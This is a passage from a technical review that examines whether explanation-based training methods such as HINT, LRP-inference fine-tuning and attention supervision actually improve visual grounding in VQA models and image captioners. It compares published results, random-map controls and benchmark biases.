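The main test was VQA-CP (VQA under Changing Priors), a rearrangement of a VQA dataset in which the common answers differ between training and test. For questions beginning "What sport", for example, the most common answer might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. A model that answers from the question alone will do badly. The table gives the conference version's accuracy figures, in per cent, by question type. It includes an adversarial method by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which uses no annotated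 regions and trains the model so that a second network can't guess the answer from the model's encoding of the question.

| Training of Up-Down | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 |
| Attention supervision | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 |
| Adversarial | 41.17 | 65.49 | 15.48 | 35.48 |
| HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 |

Overall, HINT gained 7.2 points, while attention supervision gained nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that attention supervision teaches a model to imitate human attention without requiring the model to use what it attends to.

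The breakdown by question type makes this conclusion less secure. Most of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 22 points. On "other" questions, such as those about colours or sports, HINT gained 2.9 points, only slightly more than the 2.0 gained by attention supervision. On questions about numbers, HINT did slightly worse than standard training.

Yes/no questions are also the ones on which a model can improve most easily without better grounding. The standard model was right 45% of the time, worse than a coin toss, probably because it had learned misleading patterns from the training answers. Anything that reduced its reliance on those patterns would raise its accuracy. The adversarial method, which gives the model no guidance about the image, reached 65.49% on these questions, close to HINT's 67.27%. HINT did far better than the adversarial method on "other" questions,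 but mainly because the adversarial method lost accuracy there. Control experiments that replace the human maps with random regions can test whether HINT's gain depends on those maps at all.

The three Up-Down models that the researchers trained themselves scored about the same on the ordinary VQA data: 62.85% with standard training, 63.24% with attention supervision and 63.38% with HINT. In the first version of the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small drop in accuracy on these data for HINT (62.35%) and a larger one for attention supervision (60.95%). That version also gave HINT a slightly higher accuracy on VQA-CP (47.7%) than the later one did.

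The result on VQA-CP also depends strongly on $\lambda$. According to the first version, accuracy was 42.0% with a $\lambda$ of 1, 47.7% with 10 and about 40% with 100 or 1,000, against 39.5% without HINT. A very large $\lambda$ should have little effect, because the task loss then outweighs the ranking loss. The paper's reported test accuracy is also 47.7%, so the researchers seem to have chosen $\lambda$ using the test questions, which would make the gain look larger than it would be on new data.

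When human maps covered 1.5% of the dataset instead of 6%, the gain in accuracy was smaller, at about 5 points.

#### Did better maps go with better answers?

If HINT improves answers by improving grounding, the model with the larger gain in accuracy should also show a clear change in its maps. In the first version of the paper, the rank correlation between the model's maps and the human maps rose from 0.007 to 0.06 for a model trained on VQA-CP. In the conference version, it rose from −0.007 to 0.18 for a model trained on the ordinary VQA data.

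The first pair of figures is more relevant because the large gain in accuracy came from models trained on VQA-CP. The correlation rose by only 0.05, which is very small beside a gain of seven or eight points in accuracy. The captioner's maps changed more (0.16), but its scores barely changed. These figures are hard to compare directly because the tasks and kinds of annotation differ, but they give little support to the idea that accuracy improves because the maps do.

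The correlation may also be higher in the conference version simply because the model had seen some of the test images and questions in training. They came from the VQA-CP test set, and VQA-CP rearranges the ordinary VQA data, so a model trained on the ordinary data may have seen some of them.

One result suggests that HINT changed more than the gradients. In the conference version, the region with the highest attention overlapped more with human attention maps after HINT (IoU rose from 0.57 to 0.63), although HINT doesn't train the attention weights directly. When participants compared attention maps, they judged the HINT model more trustworthy in 31% of responses and the original model in 16.5%. But attention was a very poor indicator of which regions mattered in this model, so the improvement is only weak evidence about what its answers depend on.

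### Fine-tuning with layer-wise relevance propagation

Masks and human attention maps are expensive to collect for a new dataset, so some researchers have tried to do without them. *Image captioning with weakly-supervised attention penalty* (2019) describes a captioner that uses Grad-CAM maps instead of annotated boxes to guide its attention. LRP-inference fine-tuning, from Sun and colleagues, also needs no annotations beyond the human captions.

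The method is meant to reduce hallucinated objects. At each step of a caption, the captioner adds two vectors and passes the sum to its final layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary. One vector contains mainly the image information selected by attention, and the other is the hidden state, which carries information about the caption so far. The method changes how much each number in these vectors counts.

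First the captioner writes a caption of its own. For every word that isn't a common function word such as "a" or "the", LRP then passes the word's score back through the final layer, so that each number in the two vectors receives a relevance. If $R_i$ is the relevance of number $i$ in one of the vectors, its new weight is

$$\omega_i = \frac{R_i}{\max_k |R_k|} + 1 ,$$

which lies between 0 and 2. The method multiplies each number by its weight and runs the final layer again, which gives a new set of probabilities $\hat{p}$.

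In the earlier LRP example, features for bristles, porcelain and towels together gave "toothbrush" a score of 4. If all three are in the same vector, the largest relevance is 3 and the weights are as follows.

| Feature | Contribution | Weight | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristles | 3 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Porcelain | 2 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Towels | −1 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Total | 4 | | 8.67 |

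The reweighting raises the score of the word the captioner chose, because it enlarges whatever supported that word and shrinks whatever counted against it. The scores of other words change too, but the captioner usually becomes more confident in its choice.

Training then compares the new probabilities with the human caption $y$. For captioners with standard training, the loss averages the ordinary loss and the loss for the reweighted probabilities:

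$$L = \lambda L_{\text{ce}}(p, y) + (1-\lambda) L_{\text{ce}}(\hat{p}, y), \qquad \lambda = 0.5 .$$

Self-critical training rewards captions for a high CIDEr score. For captioners trained this way, the method uses the reweighted probabilities to generate the captions that receive the reward. In both cases, fine-tuning takes one pass through the training data.

If the human caption also contains "toothbrush", the loss for the confident prediction is small and the model changes little. If it contains "comb", the added confidence in "toothbrush" makes the loss larger. The correction falls mostly on the bristle and porcelain features because they have the largest weights. Sun and colleagues compare this to a person who sees a green banana for the first time and revises their beliefs about the colour of bananas but not about their shape.

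#### What the method can't correct

HINT uses a mask to distinguish the toothbrush from the sink, but this method has no equivalent. Suppose the contributions to "toothbrush" were 1 from bristles, 4 from porcelain and −1 from towels. The weights would then be 1.25, 2 and 0.75, with the largest going to the porcelain feature. If the photograph shows a toothbrush and the human caption mentions it, the loss doesn't treat this reliance on porcelain as a mistake. The word is correct but poorly grounded, and the method may even make the model rely more on the sink.

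The method can therefore weaken a contextual cue only when the cue leads to a word that isn't in the human caption. Ordinary training has the same limitation, but LRP-inference fine-tuning concentrates the correction on the features that supported the wrong word.

The fine-tuning also uses much less of LRP than the ablation experiments did. LRP stops at the final layer, so training uses no heatmaps and the loss contains no information about location.

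#### Results

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned eight captioners on each of two datasets, Flickr30K and COCO. They compared each one with the same captioner after an equal amount of ordinary fine-tuning. This is a good control because any further training might change the results.

The main measure is the mean average precision of frequent object words, 20 for Flickr30K and 25 for COCO. A higher score means the captioner is wrong less often when it uses these words. In the table, "adaptive" is the captioner with a learned gate between image and text, and "multi-head" is the one with eight attention heads. The image features come from either a grid or an object detector's regions. Each cell gives the result after ordinary fine-tuning, then after LRP-inference fine-tuning.

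| Captioner | Precision, Flickr30K | Precision, COCO | CIDEr, Flickr30K | CIDEr, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, grid, standard | 58.5 → 60.8 | 73.7 → 74.0 | 44.6 → 43.5 | 96.2 → 92.3 |
| Adaptive, regions, standard | 60.7 → 65.0 | 79.1 → 79.8 | 53.3 → 52.2 | 107.4 → 103.0 |
| Multi-head, grid, standard | 55.5 → 59.2 | 77.2 → 76.9 | 46.5 → 47.3 | 97.1 → 97.2 |
| Multi-head, regions, standard | 64.1 → 66.1 | 81.0 → 81.2 | 52.3 → 52.7 | 105.8 → 105.7 |
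| Adaptive, grid, self-critical | 53.0 → 54.5 | 72.3 → 73.9 | 51.1 → 50.9 | 107.1 → 106.8 |
| Adaptive, regions, self-critical | 63.8 → 64.6 | 78.6 → 80.6 | 63.8 → 61.9 | 111.6 → 111.1 |
| Multi-head, grid, self-critical | 56.0 → 57.7 | 73.7 → 73.4 | 53.3 → 52.7 | 108.8 → 107.5 |
| Multi-head, regions, self-critical | 64.5 → 65.0 | 78.1 → 77.7 | 63.5 → 63.5 | 120.9 → 120.8 |

On Flickr30K, precision rose for all eight captioners, by 2.1 points on average. On COCO it rose for five and fell for three, with an average gain of about half a point. Sun and colleagues suggest that COCO has more data and a more balanced vocabulary, so its captioners have less bias to correct. They also suggest that multi-head attention was already better grounded, but their evidence came from scoring each word by its best head.

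CIDEr fell in 12 of the 16 comparisons, mostly by small amounts. The paper describes caption quality as maintained, but that isn't true of two captioners with adaptive attention and standard training. They lost about four CIDEr points on COCO while gaining less than one point of precision.

#### Does higher precision mean better grounding?

A captioner can raise its precision by using a word less often. Suppose it writes "dog" in 100 captions and is right in 70 of them. If it leaves the word out of 20 doubtful captions, 12 of which were wrong, it is right in 62 of the remaining 80. Its precision rises from 70% to 77.5%, but it misses eight more dogs and may still recognise dogs in the same way. Recall, the share of actual dogs that the captioner mentions, would fall. Sun and colleagues leave recall out because they aimed for better-grounded captions rather than a complete list of objects.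 That is a fair aim, but without recall their results can't separate better grounding from greater caution.

The choice of words is also a limitation. The COCO list contains "dog", "pizza" and "clock", but also "kitchen", "bathroom", "room" and "field". For "bathroom", the sink and the mirror are the right evidence, so a captioner that relies on them is well grounded. The list omits "toothbrush" and other small, infrequent objects, for which we expect captioners to rely most on context.

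The paper's examples show that fine-tuning can change much more than the wrong word. One captioner described people sitting around a table with a cake, which was a hallucination. After LRP-inference fine-tuning, it described them playing a video game in a living room. Because the whole sentence changed, we can't tell whether the captioner now uses better evidence or whether an early word changed and the rest of the sentence followed from it.

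Sun and colleagues also looked at which photographs benefited. For each test photograph, they found the rarest content word in its human captions and counted how often that word occurs in the training set. In most comparisons, photographs whose CIDEr scores rose had rarer words than those whose scores fell. For the multi-head captioner with regions and self-critical training on COCO, the count averaged 119 for photographs that improved and 139 for those that got worse. They conclude that the method helps where training data are scarce and slightly hurts where they are plentiful. This would be useful for unusual photographs, but the differences are modest, and CIDEr doesn't measure whether the rarer words were grounded.

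The paper doesn't report any localisation score after fine-tuning, although it used one, correctness, to compare attribution methods on the original captioners. We therefore don't know whether fine-tuning moved the captioners' heatmaps towards the objects.

Better image features made a larger difference than the fine-tuning. With ordinary fine-tuning, captioners that used detector regions had precision 3.9 to 6.3 points higher on COCO than the same designs with a grid, and 2.2 to 10.9 points higher on Flickr30K. This fits the expectation that captioners with better visual features rely less on context, but it doesn't prove it, because the detector may have helped in other ways, such as through the annotated objects it was trained on.

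## Do the gains from explanation-based training come from better grounding?

Better grounding probably explains little of HINT's large gain on VQA-CP, because a model gains just as much from training on random regions. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) found this in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* by replacing the human importance maps with deliberately wrong ones. Later studies suggest that correct maps can help a VQA model if its image features are good enough. All of this evidence comes from question answering and image classification, so it applies to captioners only indirectly.

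### Training on the wrong regions

Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned a trained Up-Down model with HINT on the questions that have human maps. They did the same with Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), a related method by Wu and Mooney, using important regions from people's written explanations. SCR penalises a model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does. It also penalises the model if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

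They then repeated the training with three kinds of wrong guidance. Inverted guidance subtracts every human score from 1, so the regions people needed become the least important. Fixed random guidance gives each region a random score between 0 and 1 and keeps it throughout training. Changing random guidance draws new scores on every pass through the data, so the model has no consistent region to learn. The table gives the average accuracy on VQA-CP over five training runs, in per cent.

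| Guidance | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard Up-Down) | 40.1 | 84.0 | 40.1 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 73.9 | 49.1 | 75.9 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 75.7 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 72.0 | 49.1 | 70.0 |
| Changing random | 48.1 | 71.9 | 49.2 | 69.6 |

On the test questions, human guidance scored within 0.2 points of wrong guidance, and none of the differences was statistically significant. HINT with human maps and HINT with random maps were also both right or both wrong on 91% to 92% of the questions, compared with only 84% for HINT with human maps and the standard model.

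Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to *regularisation*, which means anything in training that keeps a model from fitting the training data too closely. They argue that the extra loss disturbs the model enough to weaken the link it has learned between questions and common answers, whichever regions the loss favours. The fall in training accuracy fits this explanation.

To test it, they designed a loss that uses no regions at all. If $p$ contains the model's scores for all possible answers and $y$ marks the correct ones, the loss is

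$$L = L_{\text{BCE}}(p, y) + \lambda L_{\text{BCE}}(p, 0) ,$$

where $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is the ordinary loss for VQA. The second term penalises the model for giving any answer a high score, even the correct one. Fine-tuning with this loss on a fixed 1% of the training questions raised test accuracy to 48.9%, slightly more than HINT achieved with human maps.

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a grounded model would do better on both the training and test questions. This is less convincing, because if "no" is usually the right answer in training, a model that stops relying on this pattern may lose training accuracy even if it has started to use the image.

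Although the totals were equal, the scores differed by question type. On "other" questions, which are harder to guess than yes/no questions, SCR scored 48.0% with human guidance and 45.1% with random guidance. On yes/no questions, it scored higher with random guidance (74.7%) than with human guidance (70.3%). Human guidance may therefore have preserved some real use of the image, although the standard model scored 47.2% on "other" questions without any guidance. For HINT, the corresponding difference was only about half a point.

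The experiment also shows that closer agreement with human maps is weak evidence that a model was trained on the right regions. The rank correlation between the model's maps and the human maps was 0.01 before HINT and 0.10 after HINT with human guidance. It still reached 0.05 to 0.06 with random guidance, so roughly half of the improvement didn't depend on information about the right regions. Even with human guidance, the region with the highest gradient wasn't among the three most relevant to people in 70% of HINT's correct answers.

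### Why VQA-CP rewards forgetting

VQA-CP was meant to catch models that answer from the question alone. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, explain why a model can do well on it without using the image any better. (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan are also among the authors.)

The dataset sorts questions into 65 types by their first few words, groups them by type and answer, and puts each group in either the training set or the test set. As a result, answers that are common for a question type in the training set tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa.

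Suppose the answer to "Is there a…" questions is "no" 80% of the time in training and 20% of the time in the test. A model can then improve its test score without using the images. If it always answers "no", it will be right on 20% of the test questions. If it loses this bias and guesses at random, it will be right on 50%, and if it learns to always give the answer that was rarer in training, it will be right on 80%.

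Teney and colleagues built several methods to exploit this. Inverted guessing ignores the image and favours answers that were rare in training for that type of question. Another method runs a standard Up-Down model and discards its top answer. A third pairs each question with the wrong image during training and adds a loss that lowers the score of the correct answer. The last column of the table gives accuracy on 8,000 questions held out from the training data, where the common answers are the same as in training.

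| Method | All | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out questions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Up-Down | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
| Inverted guessing | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 |
| First choice ruled out | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 |
| Wrong-image loss | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 |

Inverted guessing scored far higher on yes/no questions than HINT's 67%. The wrong-image loss raised overall accuracy by 16.6 points, but almost none of the gain came from "other" questions, and accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 10.5 points. Most studies missed this kind of drop because they retrained their models on the ordinary VQA data, whose answers are more balanced, before measuring ordinary accuracy.

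Teney and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods by the "other" questions alone. On those, HINT gained 2.9 points in the original paper and 0.3 in Shrestha and colleagues' experiments.

Shrestha and colleagues also point to a possible leak. The questions with human maps have an answer distribution closer to the test set's, so a model that trains on them may learn something about the test answers. This could also have helped the models with random maps, because they trained on the same questions. The leak wouldn't explain why the loss without regions worked, since Shrestha and colleagues also got this result on random samples of the training data.

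### Can correct maps help if the features are right?

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) agree that a random control is needed, and report in *VisFIS* that human guidance improved accuracy but random guidance did not. VisFIS trains a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone and to be uncertain when it receives only the unimportant ones. It also reduces the influence of unimportant regions and aligns the model's map of important regions with the human one. On one synthetic dataset, VisFIS beat earlier methods by up to 4.7 points when the common answers changed.

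It may do better than HINT partly because it trains the model on images with regions removed, so the loss depends on what the model does without the evidence. HINT's ranking loss depends only on gradients. But Ying and colleagues found that grounding scores were no better than ordinary accuracy at predicting how well a model generalised to changed answers. One such score was the model's accuracy when it received only the important regions.

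Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that earlier tests were unfair to human maps because the features of the relevant regions were often wrong. Suppose a detector draws a box round the toothbrush but produces features for a comb. HINT would then train the model to base the answer "toothbrush" on the features of a comb. The model can't learn much from a correct map in this case, so the map might well work no better than a random one.

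In GQA, a dataset whose questions come with annotations of the relevant objects, only 30% of the training questions had complete and correct features for those objects. Important regions are usually chosen by their overlap with the annotated boxes. This method marked an average of 5.4 regions per question, but only 2.6 of them also had the right content.

To correct this, Reich and Schultz represented each region by its position and by word vectors for the object's name and attributes, which made the features readable and easy to change. They corrected misrecognised objects and added missing ones in the training data only. They chose important regions by content as well as position. The table gives Up-Down's accuracy on a GQA test set with changed answers, for the questions whose relevant features were complete. In the standard conditions, the model was trained on the detector's features,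 with important regions chosen by overlap.

| Method | Standard conditions | Corrected conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 55.92 | 62.54 |
| VisFIS | 57.60 | 68.84 |
| Attention supervision | 55.25 | 66.17 |
| HINT | 54.83 | 64.17 |
| SCR | 56.13 | 64.34 |

In the corrected conditions, all four methods beat the model without guidance, by 1.6 to 6.3 points. In the standard conditions, HINT and attention supervision did slightly worse than no guidance. Correcting the features alone added 6.6 points, more than any of the methods did.

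Reich and Schultz report no random control, but one of their comparisons partly replaces it. They kept the corrected features but returned to choosing regions by overlap alone. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points for VisFIS and 2.2 for attention supervision, but by only 0.7 for HINT and 0.4 for SCR. If guidance worked only by disturbing the model, it shouldn't matter whether the guidance was correct. So this is some evidence that VisFIS and attention supervision use the content of the maps, but weak evidence that HINT and SCR do.

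Their grounding measure supports the same conclusion. The measure, from *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich, Putze and Schultz, 2023), changes the model's input to check whether the answer relies on the relevant objects, instead of reading this off a map. On the same questions, it classed 17% of answers as well grounded without guidance, 22% with VisFIS, 21% with attention supervision, 19% with HINT and 18% with SCR. The two methods with the largest gains in accuracy therefore also had the largest gains in grounding, which wasn't clear in the original HINT results.

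These benefits didn't carry over to every model and dataset. With LXMERT, a transformer, HINT lowered accuracy in the corrected conditions from 69.9% to 67.7%, while VisFIS raised it to 72.7%. Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit on questions from the VQA dataset with human attention maps. VisFIS more than doubled the share of well-grounded answers there, from 8% to 19%, but accuracy stayed at about 28.6%. Reich and Schultz suggest that the sparse object annotations and the more open questions may explain this.

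In their reply, Reich and Schultz show that accurate guidance can help more than earlier tests suggested when the model receives the information it needs. This doesn't establish that HINT's original gain came from better grounding, because HINT used ordinary detector features, and Shrestha and colleagues found that random maps worked equally well under those conditions.

#### A test that changes the object

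In the later paper *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) ask whether tests with changed answers measure grounding at all. On the GQA version of such a test, Up-Down answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, but two thirds of those correct answers were poorly grounded. Accuracy on the test can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to grounding.

They propose changing the relevant object instead. If the answer to a question about an animal is "cat", they edit the features of the cat's region to describe a dog and leave the question and the rest of the image unchanged. The correct answer is now "dog", but a model that relied on the surroundings should still answer "cat".

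Up-Down answered only 16% of these edited questions correctly. After training with corrected features, and with no loss term on its maps, it answered 64% correctly. Some of this gain may come from the test's design, since the edited features resemble the corrected ones the model saw in training. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to rely on the object if the object's features are dependable, and that dependable features may matter more than training on maps.

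### How a map can change while the model doesn't

HINT's rank correlation measures the same gradients that HINT trains, so it could improve without better grounding. In the earlier two-feature model, "toothbrush" had a score of $0.5P_1 + 2P_2$, where $P_1$ is the toothbrush feature and $P_2$ the sink feature. Suppose training adds one more term:

$$o = 0.5P_1 + 2P_2 + 2P_1(P_1 - 1) .$$

The new term is zero when the toothbrush is either fully present ($P_1 = 1$) or absent ($P_1 = 0$). The score with both objects present is therefore still 2.5, and removing the toothbrush still lowers it by 0.5, while removing the sink lowers it by 2. But the new term is steep at $P_1 = 1$, which raises the gradient for the toothbrush from 0.5 to 2.5. The toothbrush now ranks above the sink, so HINT's ranking loss falls from 1.5 to zero, even though the word depends on the sink as much as before.

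Something similar can happen in large networks. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned image classifiers with a loss that included their attribution maps. The maps then highlighted uninformative places such as the edges of the picture, while accuracy usually fell by only about two points. When Heo and colleagues removed pixels from the images, one of the altered classifiers responded almost exactly as the original did, which suggests that it still relied on the regions in the original map.

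They altered the maps to mislead, whereas HINT moves them towards objects that are relevant. A model can lower HINT's loss by relying more on the object, and perhaps this is often the easiest way. But the loss can't distinguish this from a change in the gradients alone. Checking with a different attribution method isn't fully independent either, because altering one method's maps sometimes altered those of others.

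Conversely, a model can generalise well even when its saliency map highlights the wrong region. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to tell one cross from two in images where the position of a small box also revealed the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite position. A standard classifier relied on the box and failed. Another classifier, trained with everything outside the crosses scrambled, succeeded, although its saliency map still highlighted the box. On medical images, they found no strong relation between how well a model's maps matched the regions marked by experts and how well the model generalised.

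A model trained on its maps should therefore be tested without maps. The same caution applies to training on removed regions. VisFIS replaces a region's features with a fixed vector of −1s during training, and Ying and colleagues use the same replacement in their tests. A model could learn to respond to this vector, so painting the object out of the photograph would be a more independent test.

### What this means for captioners

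The strongest objection to HINT's VQA result applies less directly to captioning. Captions have no yes/no answers to reverse, and HINT's captioner gained only two CIDEr points on the robust split, so there is much less improvement to explain.

But the robust split has a milder form of the same weakness, because a captioner might do better on it by becoming less confident about familiar pairs. Regularisation could therefore explain both the small gain on this split and the equally small loss on the usual split just as well as better grounding could.

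In VQA, guidance from random maps produced about half of HINT's improvement in correlation. Without a corresponding figure for captioning, we can't tell how much of the captioner's rank correlation of 0.17 came from the object masks.

The argument about faulty features does apply to captioners such as Up-Down, which depend on the same kind of detector. HINT ranks the counter's box as high as the toothbrush's, so if the features of the toothbrush's box mostly describe the counter, HINT may strengthen the contextual cue it is meant to weaken.

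LRP-inference fine-tuning needs its own control that multiplies the features by random weights between 0 and 2, because the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning doesn't account for the effect of disturbing the features. Random weights might also make a captioner more cautious, and so more precise.

### A test that would settle it

The most informative experiment would be to train three copies of the same captioner on the same captions for the same length of time, one with human maps (or object masks), one with random maps, and one without maps. The random maps should be real masks from other photographs, so that their shapes and sizes are realistic. Each version would need several training runs, with settings chosen on separate validation images.

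The researchers would then take photographs showing both a toothbrush and a sink, and record the probability of "toothbrush" after fixed words that don't mention the sink, such as "a counter with a". They would paint out the toothbrush and measure the probability again, then restore it and do the same with the sink. As a control, they would paint out an area of the same size elsewhere. The table gives invented results, with two possible outcomes for the captioner trained on human maps.

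| Captioner | Original photograph | Toothbrush removed | Sink removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Random maps | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Human maps, only regularisation | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Human maps, better grounding | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Random maps make this captioner generally less confident and somewhat less dependent on the sink, but no more dependent on the toothbrush. If human maps have the same effects, their content adds nothing. If human maps improve grounding, removing the toothbrush should lower the probability of "toothbrush" much more than it does for the other two captioners, and removing the sink should lower it much less. The captioners should also write complete captions for the edited photographs, since results for fixed words may not carry over to captions they generate.

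## What do other ways of training for grounding achieve?

Training a captioner's attention on annotated boxes can double its location scores but hardly seems to make its words more accurate. Hiding the evidence for a word during training did reduce wrong words, as did changing which objects appear together in the training captions. Only one method, the Equalizer, improved both location and word accuracy, and it dealt only with the words "man" and "woman".

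These methods date from 2016 to 2021 and were designed for captioners that VLMs have since replaced, so their results are of historical interest. Unlike HINT and LRP-inference fine-tuning, they don't train on gradients or relevance scores.

### Training attention on annotated boxes

The most direct method adds a loss term for the attention weights. Liu and colleagues did this with the soft-attention captioner of Xu and colleagues. Let $\alpha_i$ be the model's weight at location $i$ when the next word of the human caption is an object word. The target weight $\beta_i$ is spread evenly over the object's box and is zero elsewhere. The extra loss is

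$$L_{\text{attn}} = -\sum_i \beta_i \log \alpha_i .$$

If the toothbrush fills 4 of 100 cells, the target weight for each of those 4 cells is 25%. An attention map that puts 2.5% of its weight on each of them has a loss of 3.7. With 20% on each, the loss is 1.6, close to the minimum of 1.4. Words such as "is" have no box, so they add nothing to this loss.

The boxes came from Flickr30k Entities. COCO doesn't link caption words to its object masks, so the researchers matched nouns to category names with word vectors. The matching made some mistakes. In one photograph, "girl" and "woman" both matched "person", so the target for each word covered both people. "Kitchen" matched "spoon", so the researchers gave scene words a uniform target over the whole image, which seems right because the whole room is the evidence for "kitchen".

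On Flickr30k, the correctness of the attention maps for the models' own captions rose from 0.52 to 0.58. Small objects gained most.

| Size of the object's box | Uniform attention | Ordinary training | Trained on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Large | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Captions improved slightly. BLEU-4, which counts runs of up to four words shared with human captions, rose from 20.1 to 21.0 on Flickr30k and from 26.9 to 27.6 on COCO. Liu and colleagues found that photographs with higher correctness had better captions, and take this as a sign that better attention improves captions. But a photograph of one large, clear object is probably easier both to attend to and to describe, so the correlation doesn't show that better attention caused the better captions.

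*Grounded Video Description* (Zhou, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2018) used three losses on annotated boxes to train a model called GVD. One trains the attention weights, much as Liu and colleagues did. Another trains the model to pick the region that matches a given object name, and the third trains it to classify each region. The paper tested GVD on Flickr30k Entities and on a new video dataset with 158,000 boxes.

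On the Flickr30k test images, F1-loc rose from 11.7 to 22.2, F1-all from 3.9 to 7.6, and CIDEr from 60.1 to 62.3. The attention loss produced most of the improvement. On the validation images, it alone raised F1-loc from 12.8 to 22.4, compared with 23.2 for all three losses together. Region classification alone lowered F1-loc to 11.5.

The paper doesn't report CHAIR, but its precision figures give a rough estimate of whether the words became more accurate. Dividing $P_{\text{all}}$ by $P_{\text{loc}}$ gives $C/A$, the share of generated object words that are correct. This share is about 30% without boxes (3.44/11.6) and about 31% with them (6.91/22.2). The estimate is rough because both precision figures are averages over object classes, and because a word can count as wrong when the human captions merely left the object out. Still, it suggests that the scores doubled almost entirely because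 the model attended to the right place more often when it wrote correct words.

GVD also shows that attention and caption quality can be only loosely connected. The model has a self-attention layer, which lets the regions exchange information before the captioner attends to them. When Zhou, Kalantidis and colleagues added this layer without training on boxes, the most-attended region was the right one for only 4% of object words in human captions, down from 22%. CIDEr fell only from 60.4 to 59.4. The captioner could evidently describe a photograph almost as well without attending to the objects it named, perhaps because the other regions' vectors now carried information about those objects.

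The same mixing makes the good location scores after box training harder to interpret, because the vector for the toothbrush's region may also contain information about the sink. The researchers added the layer because they suspected that attention on isolated regions left out useful context.

Attending to the right kind of place doesn't prevent visual mistakes either. In one photograph, the box-trained model mistook the back of a chair for a laptop and included a laptop in its caption.

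### Finding the regions without boxes

Bounding boxes are expensive to draw, so two groups looked for another source of information about where objects are. Ma and colleagues had the captioner check its own words against the image, because the region that matches a word should be easier to find once the word is known.

In this method, the captioner first writes a caption in the usual way. For each word in that caption, a small extra layer, the localiser, then computes a weight for every image region. For "toothbrush", it should give most of the weight to the region containing the toothbrush. The captioner then writes the caption again, using the localiser's weights instead of its own attention, and the loss measures how well the second caption matches the human one. The same parameters produce both captions, so training on the second also changes the attention used for the first. The localiser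 is not needed after training.

The localiser has to work from the word alone to improve grounding. When it did, F1-loc on the validation images was 14.6, compared with 11.9 for ordinary training. When it used the captioner's hidden state, which carries information about the rest of the caption, F1-loc was 11.3.

The table gives results on the Flickr30k test images, averaged over five training runs.

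| Training | F1-all | F1-loc | F1-loc per caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.08 | 11.83 | 31.83 | 59.6 |
| Rebuilding the caption | 4.98 | 13.53 | 35.54 | 61.4 |
| Annotated boxes | 8.44 | 22.78 | 63.19 | 61.1 |

Training the model to rebuild the caption achieved 12% to 21% of the improvement that training with boxes did, depending on the score. Ten participants who compared the attended regions word by word barely noticed the improvement. They preferred the new model for 28.1% of words and the old one for 24.8%, and saw no difference for the rest.

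The small gain isn't surprising, because the localiser was hardly better than the attention it was meant to correct. Given the words of human captions, it chose the right region 20.4% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the captioner's attention. Another weakness is that the loss rewards any region that helps to rebuild the caption, even one that shows only the object's surroundings. If most toothbrushes in the training set are next to sinks, the sink's region helps to rebuild "toothbrush".

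Ma and colleagues' method has an advantage for less common objects. Box training helped most with the 50 most frequent object classes, and its lead over their method shrank as the number of annotated boxes fell.

#### Learning from a matching model

*More Grounded Image Captioning by Distilling Image-Text Matching Model* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) took the locations from a second model, SCAN, which scores how well a caption fits a photograph. For each word in the caption, SCAN assigns weights to the photograph's regions and compares the word with the weighted average of the regions' vectors. It learns to score a matching caption and photograph above the highest-scoring mismatched pair in the same training batch.

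Matching captions to photographs could teach a model more about objects than captioning does. If a caption mentions a toothbrush and the most confusing wrong photograph shows another bathroom without one, the sink in both photographs doesn't help the model tell them apart.

But SCAN was worse at finding objects than Up-Down, the captioner it was supposed to teach. On human captions, the region SCAN weighted most was right for 17.6% of object words, against 19.8% for Up-Down. The researchers suspected that words such as "on" and "the", which have no clear location, were lowering SCAN's accuracy. They retrained SCAN to score only the nouns, and this version, POS-SCAN, reached 28.6%. They then trained Up-Down to imitate POS-SCAN's weights whenever the next word was a noun.

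The table shows the results on the Flickr30k validation images, before and after further self-critical training with CIDEr as the reward.

| Attention trained on | F1-loc | CIDEr | F1-loc, self-critical | CIDEr, self-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.67 | 57.1 | 10.71 | 67.1 |
| SCAN | 13.49 | 58.8 | 13.47 | 67.4 |
| POS-SCAN | 17.96 | 58.0 | 16.97 | 67.5 |
| Annotated boxes | 23.09 | 58.9 | 18.40 | 67.5 |

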